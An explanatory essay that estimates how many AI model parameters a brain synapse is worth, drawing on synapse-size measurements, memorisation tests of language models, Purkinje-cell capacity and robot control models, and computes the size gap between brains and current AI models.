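Robot models are small partly because a controller has to respond many times a second and large networks are slow, though they may also be small because movement is easy. The largest version of Google's RT-2, from 2023, had 55 billion parameters and could choose only one to three actions per second. Google DeepMind later split Gemini Robotics between a large network in a data centre and a small one on the robot, which together send 50 commands per second.

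Training data is the other limit. Language models can learn from trillions of words on the internet, but somebody has to record robot movements. The first model in the π0 series learned from about 10,000 hours of recordings. A network gains little from having far more parameters than its data can train.

RT-2 improved with size. In Google's tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, the 55-billion-parameter version succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 44% for a 5-billion-parameter version. A year later, however, OpenVLA, an academic model with 7 billion parameters, outperformed a 55-billion-parameter relative of RT-2 by 16.5 percentage points across 29 tasks. Better data and a better pretrained network evidently mattered more than an eightfold difference in size.

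Generalist AI has made the strongest claim that robots need larger models. In November 2025, it described training GEN-0 on 270,000 hours of data from people and robots handling real objects, about as many hours as a person is awake in 46 years. The company trained models of several sizes and measured how accurately each predicted the next action in tasks held back from training. Models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving as training went on, which the company calls "ossification". Models with 6 billion parameters began to benefit from the training, and those with 7 billion or more kept improving and could then learn new tasks with little extra training.

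If this is right, a 1-billion-parameter model has too few parameters for the task. Generalist AI notes that researchers have seen language models ossify too, but at around 10 million parameters. It takes the gap as a sign that physical skill requires a higher minimum capacity than language does.

This evidence comes from a company's blog post about its own product, and no outside group has the data to repeat the experiment. Prediction error also measures only indirectly whether a robot can do the job. A threshold between 1 and 7 billion parameters may depend on the network's design or how the company trained it, so a different small model might not get stuck. The comparison with language is even looser, because robot data and language data have no common unit.

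The general pattern is more believable than the exact threshold, because larger language models also make better use of large datasets. The pattern implies that we can learn from today's robot models how many parameters suit today's datasets, but not how many a robot would need to use as much experience as a person has.

### Moravec's claim about skill and reasoning

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known argument that moving and perceiving are the hard part of intelligence. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he observed that computers could already match adults at draughts and some intelligence tests but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He argued that the sensory and motor parts of the human brain are large and highly refined because animals have been under pressure to perceive and move for hundreds of millions of years. Deliberate reasoning is recent, and he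 called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought". Perceiving and moving may therefore be the hardest skills to build into a machine, even though they feel effortless to people.

The claim about size is reasonably accurate if it includes the senses. Sensory cortex has about 60 trillion synapses, and adding the low or high estimate for movement gives a total of 79 to 116 trillion, or roughly half to two thirds of the brain's synapses. Most of the lower total comes from the senses. Movement alone would qualify as "large" only if we counted neurons instead of synapses.

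Robot models seem to be evidence against Moravec's claim that skilled movement takes more machinery than reasoning. If he were right, one might expect them to be larger than language models. But the largest open-weight language models have nearly 3 trillion parameters, while a model with 3 or 5 billion can control a robot well enough to tidy a kitchen.

Comparing the sizes of language models and robot control models understates how much capacity human motor control needs relative to reasoning, for three reasons. Much of a language model's capacity stores facts, so its total size is a poor measure of what reasoning needs. The robots also have simpler bodies than people. Most of the arms in these experiments end in a two-fingered gripper with little or no sense of touch, while a human hand can move in more than twenty independent ways and has about 17,000 nerve fibres that carry touch signals.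 Finally, the robots do far less than a person, who can tie a shoelace, catch a falling cup and button a stranger's coat without any demonstrations with that particular coat.

So the small models refute only a strong version of Moravec's claim, in which even modest manual skill would require a model close to the size of a brain. They don't show how many parameters human dexterity would take. That number may not be small, since the elephant's cerebellum suggests that going from a competent limb to an exceptional one could take a lot more capacity.

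Brains may also need more tissue than the task itself requires. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so a brain that must react quickly has to do many things at once with separate cells, while a chip can reuse the same circuit many times. An animal also has to learn in its own body, in real time, and without many falls. Some of the motor system's size could be due to these limits, which a robot doesn't share.

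The tissue that does little except control movement has at least 14 trillion synapses, 1,400 times the 10 billion parameters of the largest GEN-0 models described in 2025. No model described here has matched human hands across unfamiliar tasks, but if one with 10 billion parameters did, most of those synapses would have to reflect how brains work rather than what movement requires.

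## Is one synapse worth one parameter?

The comparisons so far have counted each synapse as one parameter. Measurements of what synapses and parameters can store and compute are consistent with anywhere from about 0.01 to 10 parameters per synapse, and the lower half of that range has better support. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the number of states a synapse can be in with the amount of information a brain can retrieve from it.

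### How synapse size is turned into bits

A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. Something with N equally likely states can store log₂ N bits, so a switch with two positions stores one bit and a dial with sixteen positions stores four. To find how many bits a synapse stores, researchers need to know how many different strengths it can have.

Large synapses are stronger than small ones, so researchers can measure size instead of strength. They also need to know how precisely the brain sets that size, because small differences might be accidental. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, used a natural experiment to estimate this precision. Occasionally a neuron's output fibre makes two synapses on the same dendrite of another neuron. Both synapses connect the same two cells, so they have had the same history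 of signals. If learning set their size perfectly, they would be identical, so any difference between them shows how imprecise the process is.

The researchers found 17 such pairs in the hippocampus of three rats and measured the volume of each spine's head. Within a typical pair, the standard deviation was only 8.3% of the mean. Synapses that one fibre made on different dendrites showed no such match. Across all the spines, the largest head had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. The researchers then asked how many sizes would fit into this range if an observer had to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time, a common threshold in studies of perception:

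step between sizes = 2 × 0.083 × 1.015 ≈ 17%

number of sizes = log 60 / log 1.17 ≈ 26

bits per synapse = log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7

The 69% threshold lets an observer be wrong almost a third of the time, so 26 is a generous count. *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024) avoided this threshold by sorting 288 spine heads into separate bins, and found 24 sizes. A synapse would store 4.59 bits if all the sizes were equally common, but some were rarer, which reduced the figure to 4.1. The agreement with the first result is unsurprising because both papers used the same piece of rat brain.

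In *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* (2023), Karbowski and Urban used published measurements from several mammals, including humans, and found only 2 to 3 bits in the volume and area of a spine, and 4 to 5 bits in its length. But in Bartol and colleagues' pairs, the necks, the thin stalks that join the spine heads to the dendrite, did not match in length, so much of the variation in spine length probably does not record what the synapse has learned.

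Popular accounts greatly overstated the result. Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* put the brain's capacity at around a quadrillion bytes and its number of connections at 100 trillion. At 4.7 bits each, 100 trillion synapses would hold about 59 trillion bytes, roughly one-seventeenth of that capacity. A quadrillion bytes would require 1.7 quadrillion synapses, far more than anyone has found in an adult brain.

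### Bits per parameter in language models

Researchers measure a language model's capacity by making it memorise data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models on random data. Random data has no patterns, so a model can predict it better than chance only by storing it. The amount each model stored rose with the size of the dataset, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter across models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters.

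Other tests give lower figures. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented facts and found that they stored about 2 bits per parameter, according to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits for another family of models that had to memorise random labels. The figure evidently depends on the model's design, its training and what it has to store.

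Dividing the bits per synapse by the bits per parameter gives the number of parameters one synapse is worth. At 4.7 bits per synapse and 3.6 bits per parameter, that number is 1.3. It ranges from about 0.6, using 2 bits per synapse and 3.6 per parameter, to about 6, using 4.7 and 0.8.

These figures measure different quantities, which weakens the support they seem to give for counting one synapse as one parameter, give or take a factor of six. The parameter figure is the amount of information researchers could recover by running the model, while the synapse figure is based on the number of sizes that someone with an electron microscope could tell apart. Developers commonly store a parameter as a 16-bit number, which has 65,536 possible values, but at most 3.6 of those 16 bits were usable in these tests. Counting possible states for both would make a synapse worth 4.7/16, or about 0.3 parameters.

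### What a Purkinje cell can store

*Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* draws the same distinction for the brain. An observer with direct access to every synapse could read all the information in the synaptic strengths, but the brain can retrieve a memory only through the firing of neurons. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) notes that researchers have a well-established way to measure the information in neurons' activity but had none for the information in the connections themselves.

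The perceptron is simple enough for an exact answer. It answers yes if the weighted sum of its N inputs exceeds a threshold. Suppose it has to learn p random input patterns, each with a yes or no chosen by coin toss. There are 2ᵖ possible sets of answers. In 1965 Thomas Cover calculated how many of these sets a perceptron can produce with the right weights, for patterns with no special relationship to one another and a threshold of zero:

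C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)]

With two inputs and four patterns, this gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 possible sets. The fraction is exactly half whenever p = 2N. For a large perceptron, it falls steeply around that point, so the perceptron can learn almost any set of answers just below 2N patterns and almost none just above. Each random answer is worth one bit, so the capacity is 2 bits per weight. The calculation allows weights to take any value with unlimited precision, so even a weight with infinitely many distinguishable states provides only 2 usable bits.

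In the perceptron model of the Purkinje cell, the synapses that learn can only excite the cell, so their weights can't be negative. This halves the capacity to 1 bit per synapse. The cell must also produce the correct output when its inputs are noisy, which lowers the capacity further.

The model makes a prediction that researchers could test. At maximum capacity, half the synapses should be silent, and the share should be higher if the cell has to tolerate noise. The 80% implied by Isope and Barbour's rat recordings fits this. In 2004 Nicolas Brunel and colleagues fitted the model to those recordings and estimated that a Purkinje cell could learn up to 40,000 associations, or 5 kilobytes. With about 150,000 inputs per cell, that is

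40,000 bits / 150,000 synapses ≈ 0.27 bits per synapse

One of these synapses would be worth 0.13 parameters at 2 bits per parameter and 0.07 at 3.6 bits. Both figures are about a twentieth of those from counting distinguishable synapse sizes.

The estimate is a maximum derived from a model, and nobody has counted what a real Purkinje cell has learned. The model also assumes that the associations are unrelated, but real movements occur in sequences. Brunel and colleagues describe later work in which a cell could learn more associations when successive inputs and outputs were correlated, although a predictable output carries less than a full bit. Neurons in the neocortex are wired differently, so the 0.27-bit figure may not apply to them.

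Limited precision seems to be a minor part of the problem. In *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, Barrett and van Rossum (2008) calculated that synapses with only a few possible strengths store about as much as synapses with a continuous range, provided the number of synapses per neuron is below a critical value, which is roughly the number in real brains. This holds even though new memories overwrite old ones, which might be expected to make synapses with few strengths store much less. If synapses turned out to have 50 sizes instead of 26, estimates of their usable memory should therefore rise only a little.

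### How much do people remember?

Another approach is to measure what people have learned and divide it by the number of synapses. In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how quickly people take in lasting information from text, pictures and other material, allowed for forgetting, and added it up over a lifetime. His estimates were roughly a billion bits, or about 125 megabytes. Spread over the neocortex's 150 trillion synapses, that is one bit for every 150,000 synapses. A model with fewer than 300 million parameters could hold that much information at 3.6 bits per parameter.

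Landauer's tests measured memories that people can recall or recognise. They provide little evidence about skills such as riding a bicycle or picking out a voice in a crowd, and people may have far more of this kind of knowledge than they can report.

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, reached a higher figure by comparing people with GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model from 2020. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, made the estimate in four steps:

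1. GPT-3 could probably be compressed to 100 gigabytes without much loss.
2. It contains perhaps 100 times as much vocabulary, gossip and general knowledge as any one person, which leaves about 1 gigabyte for the person.
3. The parts of the cortex that store such knowledge make up about a tenth of it.
4. If the rest of the cortex stores information as densely, the whole cortex holds about 10 gigabytes, or 100 billion bits.

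With 100 trillion synapses, that is 0.001 bits per synapse. In 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, or about 0.01 bits per synapse, after a reader reminded him of people with exceptional memories. Kim Peek, for example, reportedly knew at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that their compressed text alone would take about 3 gigabytes.

The whole result depends on the second step, which is a guess. One commenter objected that the argument assumes what it needs to prove, namely that a language model already contains everything human-level language requires. Byrnes also admitted confusing the amount of useful information a brain stores with the amount it could store. A large model trained on a single word, for example, has an enormous capacity but stores almost no useful information.

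Parameter counts measure capacity, so they should be compared with a brain's capacity. An estimate of how much people remember, such as Landauer's billion bits, sets only a minimum for that capacity. A brain may need many more synapses than its memories would fill. Byrnes suggested that it might use the spare capacity to keep track of a huge number of unlikely ideas about the world in case evidence for one of them builds up, which might help it learn.

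### Could a synapse be worth thousands of parameters?

A synapse does more than store information. A unit in an artificial network adds up its inputs, whereas a cortical neuron treats them differently depending on where they arrive. When enough neighbouring synapses on a branch of a dendrite are active together, the branch can produce a small spike of its own, so the effect of one synapse depends on which others nearby are active.

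In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tried to measure how complicated this makes a neuron. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer simulation of a rat cortical neuron with about 1,300 synapses, then trained artificial networks to predict when it would fire, to the nearest millisecond. Matching it closely required a network with five to eight layers and millions of parameters. When they removed the simulated NMDA receptors, which produce many of the local spikes, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

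Millions of parameters for 1,300 synapses is more than a thousand parameters per synapse. But this is only an upper limit, because a different network might do the same job with fewer. Aaron Spieler and colleagues found one in 2023. They used a model whose internal variables fade slowly, as signals in a dendrite do, and matched the same simulated neuron with under 10,000 parameters:

10,000 parameters / 1,300 synapses ≈ 8 parameters per synapse

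Even 8 parameters per synapse is probably too high for a comparison of capacity. Many of those parameters describe how the cell's branches combine signals, and a real neuron doesn't learn that separately for every synapse. Copying a neuron exactly is also harder than reproducing its useful function. Byrnes compares exact copying to multiplying two numbers on a laptop by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator.

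Another argument for a higher value is that synapses change on several timescales. A synapse's response can strengthen or weaken within a fraction of a second during a burst of signals, while lasting changes in its structure take minutes or hours. Some theories describe each synapse with several linked variables, some fast and some slow, so that it can store new memories without quickly losing old ones. Each variable might then count as a separate parameter.

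Physical measurements give only limited support to counting a synapse as more than one parameter. Bartol and colleagues found that the size of a spine's head, the area of the synapse and the number of vesicles ready to release their chemical signal rise and fall together, so counting each would count much of the same information repeatedly. The width of the spine's neck matched closely within pairs but was only weakly related to head size, so it may be a second quantity that the synapse controls. Artificial networks also keep extra variables while they learn. Adam, a widely used training method, stores two additional numbers for every parameter to track its recent changes, and parameter counts don't normally include them.

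A synapse can also store information through its location. In most artificial networks, the designer fixes which units connect, and training changes only the weights. The brain can remove a synapse and grow another elsewhere. If a new synapse could form on any of 100 nearby neurons, the choice would be worth up to

log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits

which is more than its strength is worth. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity* treats this figure, too, as an upper limit for an observer who can see every synapse. The brain has to retrieve the information through firing neurons, so much of it may be unusable.

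### Copies, noise and local learning

Several features of the brain make a synapse worth less than a parameter. One is that the brain can't share weights. Many image models detect edges by applying the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. If the set covers 3 by 3 pixels, it has 9 weights. Without sharing, covering 40,000 positions would take 360,000 weights. The visual cortex has to build a separate edge detector for each part of the visual field, and each one probably has to learn independently.

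This makes a synapse in the early visual areas worth perhaps a thousandth of a parameter or less. But it can't explain a large discount for the whole brain. Byrnes puts the visual cortex at 18% of the neocortex, and broader definitions reach 30%. Even if sharing weights reduced that 30% to zero, the total would fall by less than a third.

Language models share weights too, applying the same parameters to every token in a text. A person hears or reads words mostly one after another, so the same brain tissue can process each in turn. The brain therefore doesn't need a separate copy of its language areas for each position in a sentence, and the discount for synapses used in vision doesn't apply to synapses in those areas.

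Noise is a more general handicap. A parameter has the same value every time the model uses it. When a signal reaches a synapse, the synapse often fails to pass it on. If it succeeds with probability p, the number of signals needed to average out this randomness to within a fraction CV is

n = (1 − p) / (p × CV²)

Reaching Bartol and colleagues' precision of 8.3% would take about 145 signals at a synapse that responds half the time and about 1,300 at one that responds a tenth of the time. At one signal per second, that is roughly 2 and 22 minutes. A brain that has to react in a fraction of a second can't wait that long. It can get a reliable answer by sending the same message through many synapses at once, but then it needs many synapses where a model needs one parameter.

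Unreliability may have some use, though. Bartol and colleagues compare it to dropout, a training method that randomly switches off part of an artificial network at each step so that it doesn't rely too heavily on a few units.

In reply to a reader, Byrnes estimated that synapse counts most plausibly overstate capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000 overall, which would make a synapse worth between 0.001 and 0.01 parameters. He suggested that about ten neighbouring synapses on one dendrite might act as a single connection, and that neighbouring groups of neurons might duplicate one another's work. On this view, the local spikes that make a neuron harder to simulate also make each of its synapses worth less, because it takes several synapses to trigger a spike. Byrnes said he was hazy about the details, and no experiment has shown that most of the cortex is organised this way, so the estimate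 is an informed guess.

The way brains learn may be another disadvantage. AI developers train models with backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the final error. A synapse seems to receive only local information, such as whether its two neurons were recently active, and perhaps a general signal that something went well or badly. Even in the cerebellum, where climbing fibres seem to carry error signals, Brunel and colleagues say it is unclear how each Purkinje cell could receive the right one for a complex movement. If brains adjust their synapses less precisely as a result, they may need more synapses than a model needs parameters to learn the same thing.

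### Life with half a brain

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one whole hemisphere of a child's cerebral cortex to stop severe epilepsy. How well children function after losing half the neocortex suggests that not every synapse is essential. In 2004 Margaret Pulsifer and colleagues reported on 71 children who had this operation. Most of those tested both before and after it had an IQ change of less than 15 points. Children who lose the left hemisphere early, which handles language in most people, can usually still learn to talk.

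After the operation, patients permanently lose part of their field of vision and usually most fine control of the opposite hand. Many had low IQs beforehand, and the diseased hemisphere may have been contributing little or disrupting the healthy one. A stable IQ after surgery therefore doesn't show that a healthy hemisphere is unnecessary.

These cases are good evidence that a child's brain has spare capacity, but only by a factor of about two. They don't show that a person could manage with a hundredth of the synapses. They also involve one large area taking over from another during development, which is different from every small circuit containing many copies of the same information.

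### What small models can do

The remaining evidence comes from performance. If a model with far fewer parameters than a brain has synapses can do what the brain does, each parameter must be worth many synapses.

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop backpropagation, made this argument in 2023. He said that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and language models had at most a trillion, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. He suggested that GPT-4 might have "a much better learning algorithm than us". Taken literally, holding a hundred times the knowledge in a hundredth of the connections would make each parameter worth 10,000 synapses.

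That number is too high. GPT-4 trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, which partly explains how much it knows. A person's synapses also do many things besides storing facts. Still, Hinton's observation shows that far fewer than 100 trillion parameters can store a huge amount of knowledge, which agrees with the measurements of bits per parameter.

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern finds the same observation puzzling. GPT-3 has roughly a thousandth as many parameters as the brain has synapses. If each synapse is worth many parameters, as some neuroscience results seem to imply, GPT-3 is equivalent to less than 1/100,000 of a brain. Gwern finds this hard to believe, because it would mean the brain does more than 99,999 other things that each need a whole GPT-3. But if GPT-3 is equivalent to at least a thousandth of a brain, the brain seems to waste its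 synapses, despite strong evolutionary pressure to save energy.

Gwern suggests that the extra synapses help people generalise from little experience. If so, they would have a purpose even though they store few additional facts. But the puzzle depends on an impression of how much GPT-3 can do, and there is no scale for measuring a thousandth of a brain's abilities.

Image and sound models are smaller still. OpenAI's Whisper, which transcribes speech in many languages, has about 1.6 billion parameters. The original version of Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text, has 890 million. Under the broad definition, the visual cortex has about 40 trillion synapses, some 45,000 times as many as Stable Diffusion has parameters. Lack of training data doesn't explain the brain's greater size, at least for pictures. Stable Diffusion was trained on about 2 billion images. A child who took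 in ten images per second would see as many by the age of nine, although far more of them would be nearly identical.

Part of this gap comes from weight sharing. The models' tasks are also narrower than sight. Stable Diffusion produces still pictures, refining each one over many passes through the same network. The visual cortex has to recognise moving objects almost instantly, judge their distance using two eyes, and guide the hands towards them.

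In 2023, language models appeared to need hundreds of billions of parameters to approach human ability, a hundred times as many as image models. A year later, much of that difference had disappeared. Models with 7 billion parameters were outperforming GPT-3, which is 25 times larger. Developers had learned that the earlier models were badly undertrained for their size, and had also improved the training data.

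This correction strengthens the case that brains use more connections than a task requires. But it also shows that performance can't give a fixed number of parameters per synapse. If that number depended on the size of the smallest model with a given ability, it would have fallen by a factor of 25 in a few years, even though brains hadn't changed.

### A range for parameters per synapse

To compare the main estimates, we can convert them to parameters per synapse by dividing bits per synapse by 0.8 to 3.6 bits per parameter. If an estimate already gives this ratio, we can use it directly.

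| Basis of the estimate | Parameters per synapse |
|---|---|
| Matching a simulated neuron's output | up to 8 |
| Distinguishable synapse sizes, 2 to 4.7 bits | 0.6 to 6 |
| Usable memory of a Purkinje cell, 0.27 bits | 0.07 to 0.3 |
| Byrnes's estimate of overstated capacity | 0.001 to 0.01 |

A defensible range is 0.01 to 10 parameters per synapse, most likely between 0.1 and 1. The upper limit is the most that counts of synapse sizes and simulations of dendrites can support. Values in the thousands depend on an inefficient copy of a neuron. The lower limit assumes that noise, duplication and weaker learning rules reduce a synapse's capacity a hundredfold. Lower values are possible, but they rest on guesses about how the cortex is organised or on how much people remember, which does not measure capacity.

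The Purkinje cell estimate is the most relevant evidence because, like the tests of language models, it counts information that can be retrieved. It is also the main reason to favour values below one parameter per synapse. A similar estimate for neurons in the neocortex, where most of the synapses are, would narrow the range more than a more precise count of synapse sizes.

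## What gap remains when like is compared with like?

The size gap between a human brain and an AI model depends on four numbers: how many synapses the brain has, what share of them to exclude, how many parameters each remaining synapse is worth, and how many parameters the model has. Excluding the tissue that does little except move the body narrows the gap by about a tenth. The number of parameters per synapse matters far more, because defensible estimates range from 0.01 to 10.

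### A formula for the gap

The four numbers combine as follows:

G = kS(1 − m) / P

S is the number of synapses, m the share of synapses removed, k the number of parameters per synapse, and P the number of parameters in the model. The gap, G, is above 1 when the brain is larger and below 1 when the model is larger.

Suppose S is 100 trillion, k is 1, and P is 5 trillion, which is Patel's guess for a frontier model. With nothing removed, the gap is 100/5 = 20. Other values of k and m give these gaps:

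| Share removed (m) | k = 10 | k = 1 | k = 0.1 | k = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 20 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 180 | 18 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| 32% | 136 | 14 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 95% | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The 10% estimate roughly matches the tissue that does little except control movement, while the 32% estimate includes every synapse that may help with it. Neither estimate supports attributing half the brain to motor control.

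Setting G to 1 shows how much one would have to remove to close the gap:

m = 1 − P/(kS)

At one parameter per synapse, 95% of the brain's synapses would have to be removed for it to match a model of 5 trillion parameters. At 0.1 parameters per synapse the share is 50%, and below 0.05 the model is already larger than the whole brain. In the likeliest range, between 0.1 and 1 parameters per synapse, removing 10% of the synapses leaves the brain 1.8 to 18 times as large as the model.

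The motor share affects the gap less than the other three inputs do. Choosing a share of 32% instead of 8% changes the gap by a factor of about 1.4. The gap varies threefold across estimates of the synapse count, fivefold across guesses for the size of frontier models (2 to 10 trillion parameters), and a thousandfold across the defensible range of k.

### The gap for an open-weight model

Patel's figure is a guess, but Kimi K3.1 Pro has a published size of 2.8 trillion total and about 104 billion active parameters. With 100 trillion synapses, the gaps are:

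| Share removed | Total parameters, k = 1 | Total parameters, k = 0.01 | Active parameters, k = 1 | Active parameters, k = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36 | 0.36 | 962 | 9.6 |
| 10% | 32 | 0.32 | 865 | 8.7 |
| 50% | 18 | 0.18 | 481 | 4.8 |

If each synapse counts as 0.01 parameters, the model is larger than the brain when all its parameters are counted, but smaller when only the active ones are. The total is the right number to compare with a count of all synapses.

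The like-for-like comparison for active parameters is with active synapses. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates that an average synapse receives between 0.1 and 1 signals per second. A person reading 250 words a minute spends about a fifth of a second on each token. In that time, roughly 2 to 20% of synapses, or 2 to 20 trillion, receive a signal. That is 19 to 190 times the 104 billion active parameters. The calculation is rough because firing rates vary widely between neurons, but its range includes the ratio of 36 between total synapses and total parameters. The gap of nearly a thousand comes from counting idle synapses but not idle parameters.

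### What may fairly be removed

The objection from movement reasonably assumes that the comparison should exclude only brain tissue for tasks the model does not do. If this principle is applied consistently, the share of the brain that counts depends on the kind of model. The visual cortex has to be included if the model accepts images, as does the motor tissue if it drives a robot.

The earlier regional estimates imply that about 25% of the brain's synapses serve vision under a broad definition, 7% hearing and 4% touch. Tissue that does little except control movement adds about 10%. For a model of 5 trillion parameters, at one parameter per synapse, this gives:

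| What the model handles | What to remove | Share removed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Vision, hearing, touch, movement | 46% | 11 |
| Text and images | Hearing, touch, movement | 21% | 16 |
| Text, images and sound | Touch, movement | 14% | 17 |
| All of these, plus a robot body with touch sensors | Nothing | 0% | 20 |

The removal narrows the gap most for a text-only model, nearly halving it. Most of that reduction comes from excluding the senses, and much of it disappears once the model also accepts images.

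The shares for the senses are also generous, because people might use some areas that the broad definition counts as visual cortex to think about things out of sight. In people born blind, parts of the visual cortex respond to speech and Braille, so tissue that handles vision in most people can evidently serve other functions.

No current model fits the table's last row well, because the models that control robots have billions of parameters rather than trillions. The counterpart to Physical Intelligence's π0.6 is the brain tissue for seeing and moving, which has about 35 trillion synapses if the whole brain has 100 trillion. That is 7,000 times the model's parameter count, but a robot running π0.6 also does far less than a person.

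A fair comparison that subtracts the brain's motor areas should also subtract the parts of the model used for things the person doesn't do. By Byrnes's guess, GPT-3 held about 100 times as much general knowledge as any one person, and a large model also writes in dozens of languages. If half of a model's parameters hold material that no single person knows, setting them aside halves P and doubles the gap, which cancels the effect of removing half the brain. Nobody knows the real share.

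Learning raises a similar problem. A person's synapses keep changing, while a model's parameters normally stay fixed once developers release it. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, Marblestone, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, suggested that many of the brain's neurons and synapses might exist to help it learn, and that a much smaller system might be able to perform a task once the brain has learned it. If he is right, the part of the brain to exclude from a comparison with a finished model could be far larger than the motor areas. No one has measured that part, and a comparison of how well brains and models learn would have to include it.

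### Counting only the language areas

Instead of starting with the whole brain and removing what a model doesn't need, one can start with nothing and add the regions that do the model's task. Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, did this for language models in 2022:

1. The cortex has about 16 billion neurons. At 1,000 synapses each, that makes 16 trillion synapses, and each counts as one parameter.
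2. The classic language regions are Broca's area in the frontal lobe and Wernicke's area in the temporal lobe. Together they take up 3 of the roughly 50 Brodmann areas, a traditional division of the cortex based on how its cells are arranged. That is about 6%.
3. The two regions therefore have 400 to 700 million neurons, equivalent to 400 to 700 billion parameters.

Six per cent of 16 billion is 960 million, so Millidge's range corresponds to 2.5–4.4% of the cortex. He called 6% a little high, which may explain the difference.

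Google's PaLM, one of the largest language models at the time, had 540 billion parameters. Millidge reasoned that if parameters and synapses are equivalent, language models should have been about as good at language as people. He thought this was true to within an order of magnitude, and was surprised that brains and models seemed to need about the same number of connections for the same task.

The agreement depends on the assumption of 1,000 synapses per neuron. Millidge chose it from the bottom of a range of 1,000 to 10,000, partly because it was easy to work with and partly because some types of neuron have fewer synapses than others. But samples of human neocortex suggest a total of about 150 trillion synapses, which is 9,400 for each of 16 billion neurons. Replacing his assumption with this figure gives

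150 trillion × 2.5% ≈ 4 trillion

150 trillion × 6% = 9 trillion

The language areas would then have 7 to 17 times as many synapses as PaLM had parameters. For a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the ratio would be only 1.3 to 3.2.

Millidge also tried the method on sight and hearing, where it worked badly even with his own numbers. He estimated that the visual cortex has 3 to 5 trillion synapses, against Stable Diffusion's 890 million parameters, and that the auditory cortex has 0.7 to 1 trillion, against Whisper's 1.6 billion. If each model matched its brain region, a synapse would be equivalent to about one parameter in the language areas, 0.002 in the auditory cortex and 0.0003 or less in the visual cortex.

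Synapses in different parts of the neocortex are unlikely to differ in value by a factor of several thousand. Weight sharing and the models' narrower tasks explain some of the difference. Marblestone told Open Philanthropy that nobody knows how complicated the visual cortex's task is. It might be recognising objects, or predicting what the animal will sense next and what rewards will follow. Any comparison between the visual cortex and an image model is therefore highly uncertain.

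The same doubt applies to language. Broca's area helps control the muscles used in speech, as Millidge noted, and a language model doesn't speak. The apparent match between PaLM and the language areas is best treated as a coincidence that depended on the models available in 2022 and a low synapse count.

### Where the language network is

Neuroscientists have also revised the map that Millidge used. Evelina Fedorenko's group at MIT locates the language network separately in each person. The researchers scan volunteers' brains as they read sentences and strings of made-up words, then look for areas that respond more strongly to the sentences. In most people, these areas are in the left frontal lobe and along much of the side of the left temporal lobe, with weaker responses in the matching parts of the right hemisphere. They only partly overlap with the classic regions. For example, part of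 Broca's area responds to many kinds of difficult tasks rather than specifically to language.

The size of the language network depends on how strong a response has to be to count. If the network occupies 3 to 10% of the neocortex, it has 4.5 to 15 trillion synapses, which is 1.6 to 5.4 times the number of parameters in Kimi K3.1 Pro. The language regions in the cerebellum would add little, because the whole cerebellum has only 10 to 21 trillion synapses. The new map therefore changes the result less than the corrected synapse count does.

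### Are language areas the right match for a model that reasons?

Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued in *Nature* in 2024 that language is mainly a tool for communicating, and that people do not need it for most kinds of thinking. They cited evidence that some people with severe aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems and play chess. They also cited evidence that in healthy people, the language network responds little to arithmetic and many other reasoning tasks. These tasks instead activate other areas, including a network in the frontal and parietal lobes that responds to many kinds of demanding problems.

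The patients with aphasia show that language and reasoning use largely separate tissue in adults. But these patients had learned to reason before they lost language, so they do not show that a child could learn to reason without it.

Language areas alone are a suitable match for a model that only produces fluent text. But current models also solve mathematical problems and write software, tasks for which people rely heavily on other parts of the brain. Millidge thought the models of 2022 were poor at tasks such as abstract logic because those tasks probably depend on other brain regions. Models are now much better at such tasks, so those regions belong in the comparison.

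No one has mapped exactly which regions those are. A generous choice is all of the neocortex outside the sensory and motor regions, which is about 53% of the neocortex, or 80 trillion synapses. The table below shows how the gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro depends on what is counted. It uses 170 trillion synapses for the whole brain, instead of the round 100 trillion, because the regional figures come from the higher estimates.

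| Tissue counted | Synapses | Gap at k = 1 | Gap at k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language areas, 6% of the neocortex | 9 trillion | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| Language network, 10% of the neocortex | 15 trillion | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Neocortex outside the sensory and motor regions | 80 trillion | 29 | 2.9 |
| Whole brain without tissue used mainly for movement | 153 trillion | 55 | 5.5 |
| Whole brain | 170 trillion | 61 | 6.1 |

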